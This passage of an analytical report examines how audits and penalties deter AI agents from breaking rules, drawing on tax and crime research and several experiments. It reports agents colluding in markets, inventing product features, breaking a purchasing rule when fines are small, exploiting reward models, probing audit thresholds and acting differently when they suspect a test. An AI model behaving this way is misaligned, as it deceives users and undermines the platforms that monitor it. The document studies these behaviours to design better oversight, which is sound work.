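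A platform could use the same method by comparing agents' claims with records from suppliers and payment services. Suppose it can check 8,000 of its 10,000 daily actions this way for 0.05 each, and audits 6.25% of the rest. It then spends 900 a day, instead of the 2,500 it would spend auditing 6.25% of all 10,000. The records have to come from someone who does not gain from the false claim, because a supplier colluding with the agent can send a matching false invoice.

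Third-party reporting does not explain everything, however. More than half of self-employed Danes were compliant as far as the auditors could tell, although nobody else reported most of their income. In Britain, third-party reports predicted how much people hid but not whether they hid anything. (The British figures cover only people who have to file their own returns, who tend to have more complicated incomes.)

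Some people may comply because they overestimate the risk of an audit. In laboratory experiments published in 1992, James Alm, Gary McClelland and William Schulze found that some participants treated a small chance of an audit as if it were much larger. But a British taxpayer who cared only about average income would have to overestimate the chance 18-fold to comply. The error could be smaller for someone who dislikes risk or knows that large discrepancies attract targeted audits. Overestimation probably adds to compliance but is unlikely to explain most of it.

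The best evidence that some people pay taxes willingly comes from a church tax in Germany that nobody enforced. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues reported in 2016 that about a fifth of the people who owed it paid at least the full amount. The rest paid less than they owed, so willingness alone would not sustain a tax system.

Appeals to conscience do not seem to create much of this willingness. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) describes the larger experiment, with about 47,000 taxpayers, that included the Minnesota letters about audits. Some taxpayers received a letter about either the public services that taxes pay for or how many people pay honestly. Blumenthal and colleagues later found little or no evidence that either letter increased compliance overall.

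For wages, third-party reporting is the strongest of the three explanations. For the self-employed, the evidence does not show how much of the apparent compliance is due to conscience, to fear of an audit, and to cheating that the auditors missed.

### Certainty and severity

Research on crime mostly supports the view, which Becker noted among judges, that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that the chance of getting caught has a clearer effect than the length of the sentence. For example, after a bombing in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded the city's Jewish institutions. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks but did not fall one or two blocks away.

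The severity of a sanction has some effect too. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would also serve the rest of the old sentence. The time left varied among them for reasons that had little to do with their character. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found that each additional month left to serve reduced reoffending by 1.3%, so an additional year would reduce it by about 15%.

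Two differences make it hard to apply this research to random audits. A police guard, unlike an audit, can stop a thief on the spot, so some of the reduction in Buenos Aires may not be deterrence. Also, most of a long prison sentence lies in the distant future, whereas a fine is due at once. If an offender gives each year of prison 20% less weight than the year before, doubling a sentence from five years to ten makes it seem only a third worse, while doubling a fine doubles the loss. In the laboratory inspection games, where people lost points immediately, a heavier penalty clearly reduced theft.

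Certain punishment is also not always enough to deter people. Under a programme in Hawaii called HOPE, people on probation took random drug tests and went straight to jail for a few days if they failed. A 2009 evaluation by Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman found that after a year, participants were 55% less likely than others on probation to have been arrested for a new crime. But when researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in four other American states, arrests did not fall overall. Ordinary probation may already have been stricter in those states than in Hawaii, and some participants may have been unable to stop using drugs whatever the penalty.

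### Which findings apply to AI agents

The results that depend on records and financial incentives should apply to AI agents with little change. Comparing two records exposes a false claim whether a person or a program made it. If operators choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the ones in Gujarat. An agent that maximises profit will also move to violations that nobody audits, as the Indonesian officials apparently did, even if it feels no fear or shame.

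Audit findings about an agent stay useful only while the agent's circumstances stay the same. If an audit establishes that a supplier charges 3 per item, a claim for 5 the following month will stand out. If the operator changes the supplier or the model every week, the findings soon become uninformative, just as last year's dividends are a poor guide to this year's. The lasting effects found in Britain and America therefore probably overstate what a platform would gain from auditing agents that change often.

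Warnings work only on whoever reads them and cares about the penalty, and that may be the operator rather than the agent. The public meetings in Indonesia relied on officials' standing among their neighbours. An agent has no such standing to lose, though its operator may fear bad publicity.

An operator with many agents can measure the audit rate, so exaggerated fear of audits will not last. A trained conscience is also less stable than a taxpayer's, because a single update can change thousands of copies at once. A program that calculates the odds correctly would not show the bomb-crater effect, but a language model that learned from human writing might.

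## What experiments with AI agents have found

A penalty applied during training changes the AI model itself, even if the model has no information about the penalty. Once the model is in use, a penalty works only if the agent reads about it or incurs it and then changes its behavior. Providers can use both kinds of penalty, but a platform has to rely mostly on the second, so it can't assume that results from training apply to its own penalties.

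### Penalties during training

Providers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Some answers score higher than they should. Wang and colleagues found that one of their reward models gave higher scores to invented details than to admissions of uncertainty. When asked about nonexistent studies, laws or towns, the language models trained on its scores made up an answer 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% to 95% before that training.

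They then added random audits to the training. Unaudited answers earned their ordinary score, while audited answers earned a score from two larger, more reliable reward models, minus a fine if the ordinary score had been too high by more than a set tolerance. The fine was proportional to the excess. In three versions of the training, the audit rate multiplied by the fine rate was 1, so Becker's theory predicts equal deterrence. Two AI judges then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts before and after this training.

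| Training | Audit rate | Fine rate | Trained model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% |
| Random audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted audits | about 8% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Reliable score for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

Quality rose by about 4 percentage points for a tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 6.5 points). Quality was only slightly higher with rare audits and severe fines than with no audits. Most of the improvement came as the audit rate rose from 2% to 5%, and quadrupling the rate from there added only half a point.

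The rare audits did reduce exploitation of the reward model. Without audits, 41% of the model's gain in score was undeserved according to the reliable reward models. Auditing 2% of answers cut this share to 20%, about the same as auditing 5% did. The severe fines therefore discouraged undeserved scores but hardly improved the answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in the training signal. Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% audit rate selected about ten. The tolerance was set so that a tenth of the original model's answers exceeded it, so at first only about one answer per step was fined. That one answer could outweigh most of what the model learned from the others. This effect comes from the training method and doesn't show that certain punishment deters the model more than severe punishment, as research on crime suggests it does for people. Limiting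 the influence of any one answer might make rare audits work better, but it would also weaken the fine.

More frequent audits also give the model more reliable scores to learn from, which could help even without fines. At a 5% audit rate, audits without fines improved the result by only 1.4 points. There was no test of audits without fines at 20%, where the effect may have been larger.

The targeted audits checked an answer whenever the ordinary reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. They gave the best result of any partial auditing, but they used more audits than planned. The threshold for the score difference would have selected 5% of the original model's answers, but it selected about 8% as training changed the answers. Random audits at the 5% rate raised quality by about as much per thousand audits (0.28 points, compared with 0.26 for targeted audits), and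 the number of random audits was predictable.

The model may have learned to stay just below the threshold for a targeted audit, but the evidence is weak. About 3.7% more answers fell just below it than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, and the model did not avoid audits on a large scale. The case against fixed audit thresholds therefore still rests mainly on theory and on how people behave.

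All the trained models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the audit experiments used only one pairing of model and reward model. A much larger model might be better at finding answers that deceive the auditor too.

### Training the auditor as well

Wang and colleagues fixed the audit rate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues instead train two models together, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. This is an inspection game between two models that are both still learning. Suppose the auditor earns *b* for catching a violation, pays *a* for each audit, and loses *e* whenever it audits an honest answer. If audits never err, the equilibrium is

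audit rate = *g* / *F*

share of honest answers = (*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *e*).

With the platform's numbers, this gives the same 5% audit rate and 10% violation rate as the earlier inspection game with perfect detection. If the auditor also loses 4 for each honest answer it checks, violations rise to 18%. A penalty meant to protect honest agents from needless audits can therefore increase violations.

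With fixed rewards, the models may never reach this equilibrium, and training does not generally pull them back if they drift away from it. The outcome a user would like best, an honest solver and an idle auditor, is not an equilibrium in this or any other inspection game. But models change gradually, so a provider can hold the models near that outcome if it keeps adjusting the rewards. It must adjust them slowly enough to see how the models respond.

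Agarwal and colleagues automated the adjustment with a program that chooses among eight sets of rewards. After each round of training, the program tests both models on new problems and scores the results. A correct answer that the auditor accepts counts 1, an error it catches 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an error it misses −1. To choose the next set, the program draws a random number for each set from a range centred on that set's recent scores, using a wider range for sets it has rarely tried. It then uses the set with the highest number. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours rewards that have worked while still testing the others.

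The experiment tested this method on programming problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test designed to expose a bug. Every incorrect program counted as a hallucination. With adaptive rewards, incorrect programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all the solver's responses, including those where it declined. The best of the other methods, which trained both models with fixed rewards, ended at 59.8%, so the adaptive method's hallucination rate was 52% lower.

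This improvement came partly from the solver declining more often. On a separate set of problems, it wrote incorrect programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% after training with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost everything. Giving agents too much credit for stopping has the same drawback.

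Each method had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the difference. Many incorrect programs are honest mistakes, so the experiment only indirectly tests whether penalties deter deliberate violations. Luo and colleagues' retraining against collusion is closer to a direct test, but it penalised every violation rather than a random sample.

### Telling an agent about the penalty

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested the deterrence condition more directly. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with a required environmental certificate charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The instructions stated the fine and described the chance of an audit in words, using one of three descriptions. To calculate expected fines, the experimenters assumed these descriptions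 meant 20%, 50% and 80%.

The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, complied when the instructions mentioned the regulation without ordering the agent to follow it.

| Stated chance of an audit | Fine | Expected fine | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Not mentioned | | 40% |
| "Unlikely but possible" | $2,400 | $480 | 10% |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | $2,400 | 66% |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | $5,760 | 86% |

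When the instructions mentioned a penalty, compliance rose with the penalty's expected size, as the deterrence condition predicts. But compliance was lower with a weak penalty than with no mention of a penalty. This also happened when the instructions ordered the agent to use a certified supplier, where compliance was 100% with no penalty mentioned, 34% with the weak penalty and 100% with the strongest.

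Half the models complied less when the softer wording came with a weak penalty. Kimi K2.5's compliance fell from 93% to 40%, for example, and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 60% to 8%. Others, such as GPT-OSS-120B, followed the rule almost regardless of the penalty.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect among parents in 2000. After daycare centres introduced a fine for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for extra time. The purchasing agents also seem to have treated a small fine as a price. At the middle level, Gemini 3 Flash complied 64% of the time when the instructions called the payment a "fine" and 28% when they called it a "charge".

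A platform that publishes its audit rate and penalty should therefore set them so that the expected penalty exceeds the gain from a violation. At the break-even audit rate of 6.25%, agents that responded like Gemini 3 Flash under the softer wording would still break the rule about a third of the time. Auditing 15% of actions would raise the expected penalty to 2.4 times the gain, as in the table's last row, and would leave about one violation in seven. The platform should also state the rule as an order.

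Other information in the instructions could affect compliance more than the penalty did. When a user said that the certified suppliers were too slow for an urgent order, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less under the weak penalty. A company policy of cutting costs reduced compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models, whatever the fine. Under that policy, agents were to ignore fines only if the expected fine was less than the saving. This wasn't the case at the highest fine, so these agents weren't following the policy there. Telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another office had just paid a fine raised its compliance from 8% to 92% under the weak penalty. Publicising actual penalties may therefore be a cheaper way to deter agents than extra audits.

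The experiment can't show whether the chance of an audit or the size of the fine matters more, because the two rose together. Each combination had at most 25 runs, so a single percentage could be wrong by about 10 points either way. The agents also made just one purchase and never paid a fine.

The deterrence condition depends only on the size of the penalty relative to the gain, but models may also respond to the absolute amounts. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied all the payoffs in a cooperation game by 0.1, 1 or 10. This does not change the best strategy, but the models' cooperation still varied with the stakes. A penalty that works for small purchases may therefore need retesting for large ones.

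Agents may respond to the risk of detection even if nobody mentions an audit. *DecepEval* (2026) measured how often agents deceived users when they had an incentive to. The rate was 37% in software engineering, where running a program can expose a false claim, and more than 70% in medicine, law and finance. The difference could be because easy checking deters deception, but these fields also differ in many other ways.

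### When agents experience penalties

Markets that last for many rounds can show how agents react to penalties they have received. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They couldn't communicate, but they often divided the market, each mostly making one product and facing little competition.

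Some pairs of firms had no rule against collusion, others had a written ban, and a third group faced public rules with penalties. A program checked the market every round for signs of collusion, such as each firm concentrating on one product. A flagged firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. If it competed again, it could earn credits that reduced its fines. Every round, the agents received a notice explaining their status and how to recover.

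Collusion was severe in 50% of runs without a rule, 44% of runs with a written ban, and 5.6% of runs with penalties. The difference between no rule and a written ban is small enough that it could be due to chance. Penalties reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models. In two of the six, average collusion was higher with the ban than without a rule. The increase was clear for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents and slight for Gemini 2.5 Flash paired with Grok-4 Fast.

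The threat alone did not keep most agents from colluding. The 90 runs with penalties produced 427 fines, nearly five per run, and only nine runs had no enforcement. Much of the improvement seems to have come after agents had received a penalty. The notices may also have helped, because they told agents what to change. The program checked for the same signs the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents that learned to collude in some other way would have appeared honest.

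A platform that audits at random would give agents much less of this experience. In a market of 50 rounds, an audit rate of 6.25% means about three audits per firm. To keep the expected penalty the same, the platform would have to make fines 16 times as large, or between 5.6 and 16 times a round's profit. Fines of that size might bankrupt a firm before it learned anything.

In many markets, a platform also can't check the truth. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied agents that wrote product listings and often invented features to attract buyers, even when told to be honest. The platform saw only complaints, some of which came from satisfied customers by mistake. It gave each merchant a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which affected sales and recovered gradually over time. When more than about 7.5% of customers complained, the merchant's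 reputation fell by

*c* × (1 + 3.6 × *r*) × (complaint rate − 7.5%),

where *c* sets the overall severity.

The tolerance of 7.5% protects honest merchants, who receive complaints from about 5% of customers. The factor containing *r* makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as heavy for merchants with the best reputation. Because buyers trust these merchants more, they notice fewer of their lies, and the same lie leads to fewer complaints. Harrington's scheme instead treats agents with good records leniently.

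Yang and colleagues compared this rule with no penalty and with five other penalties: a flat penalty, their rule without the tolerance, and three standard ways of tracking complaints over time. Their rule protected buyers and honest merchants best overall with all four models they tested. Honest merchants kept all their sales under their rule, compared with 91% under the flat penalty, 89% without the tolerance, and 96% under the three standard methods.

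Agents were also told to cheat just enough to stay below the tolerance. They misjudged it and invented 47% to 77% of the features they added, so their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. An agent that calculated perfectly could mislead only 2.3% of buyers without being penalized. This rises to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common, and the rule fails when complaints about lies are barely more common than mistaken ones.

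The penalty alone hardly changed how much the agents lied. It protected buyers by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, which is closer to removing those merchants from the market than to deterring them from lying. Agents lied less only when, after their rating dropped, they also received a short note asking them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. If the note stayed in their memory, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without that memory, agents started lying again once their reputation recovered.

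Yang and colleagues ruled out the simplest alternative explanation by giving some penalised agents a general note at the same moments, which had almost no effect. Instructions that explained the link between lies, reputation and sales didn't work well either, as agents often mentioned the link in their reasoning but still invented about half of the features they added. Cahyono's colluding agents similarly ignored a deduction of points, though some stopped colluding when a message also named the violation.

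These results suggest that a platform should explain every penalty to the agent and remind it of the penalty in later tasks. Yang and colleagues avoided mentioning honesty in the note because they wanted to measure self-interest. When they did mention it, agents became more honest even when lying carried no penalty. A platform that only wants to reduce lying therefore has no reason to avoid mentioning honesty.

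### More capable agents

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and stronger ones may respond more strategically. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested five models in repeated games where they reported the factors behind a result. An audit rule called proportional auditing gave the models an incentive to leave out real causes, and on average they did so more often under that rule. The pattern was clearer in the two strongest models when they had more rounds and could see their accumulated results.

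Better strategic reasoning could help or harm a platform. An agent that calculates correctly has less reason to break the rules when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, and it may not need a note to connect a penalty with its cause. But it can also find gaps in an audit rule. The merchants that tried to cheat just below the tolerance failed because they misjudged it, and a stronger model might succeed.

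Capable models may also recognise that they are in an experiment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research showing that models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. A model may comply more than it would in real use in order to look good, or cheat more because it treats the market as a game in which nobody gets hurt. Comparing groups within one experiment removes some of this bias, unless the penalty itself makes the situation look like a test. In the toner experiment, mentioning random audits often reduced compliance, so it did not simply prompt the models to behave well.

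For these reasons, the results are better evidence that penalties can change agents' behavior than of how large a penalty a platform needs. None of the experiments on deployed agents varied the audit rate and the fine separately. A platform could do this by offering agents a gain of 10 for breaking a rule and comparing a 2% audit rate with a fine of 600, a 5% rate with a fine of 240, and a 20% rate with a fine of 60. The expected fine is 12 in each case. The platform would also have to record the violations that audits missed, without letting the agents know. Distinguishing a violation rate of 10% from one of 15% would take about 700 independent decisions per group, and more if the agents were copies that tended to make the same choices.
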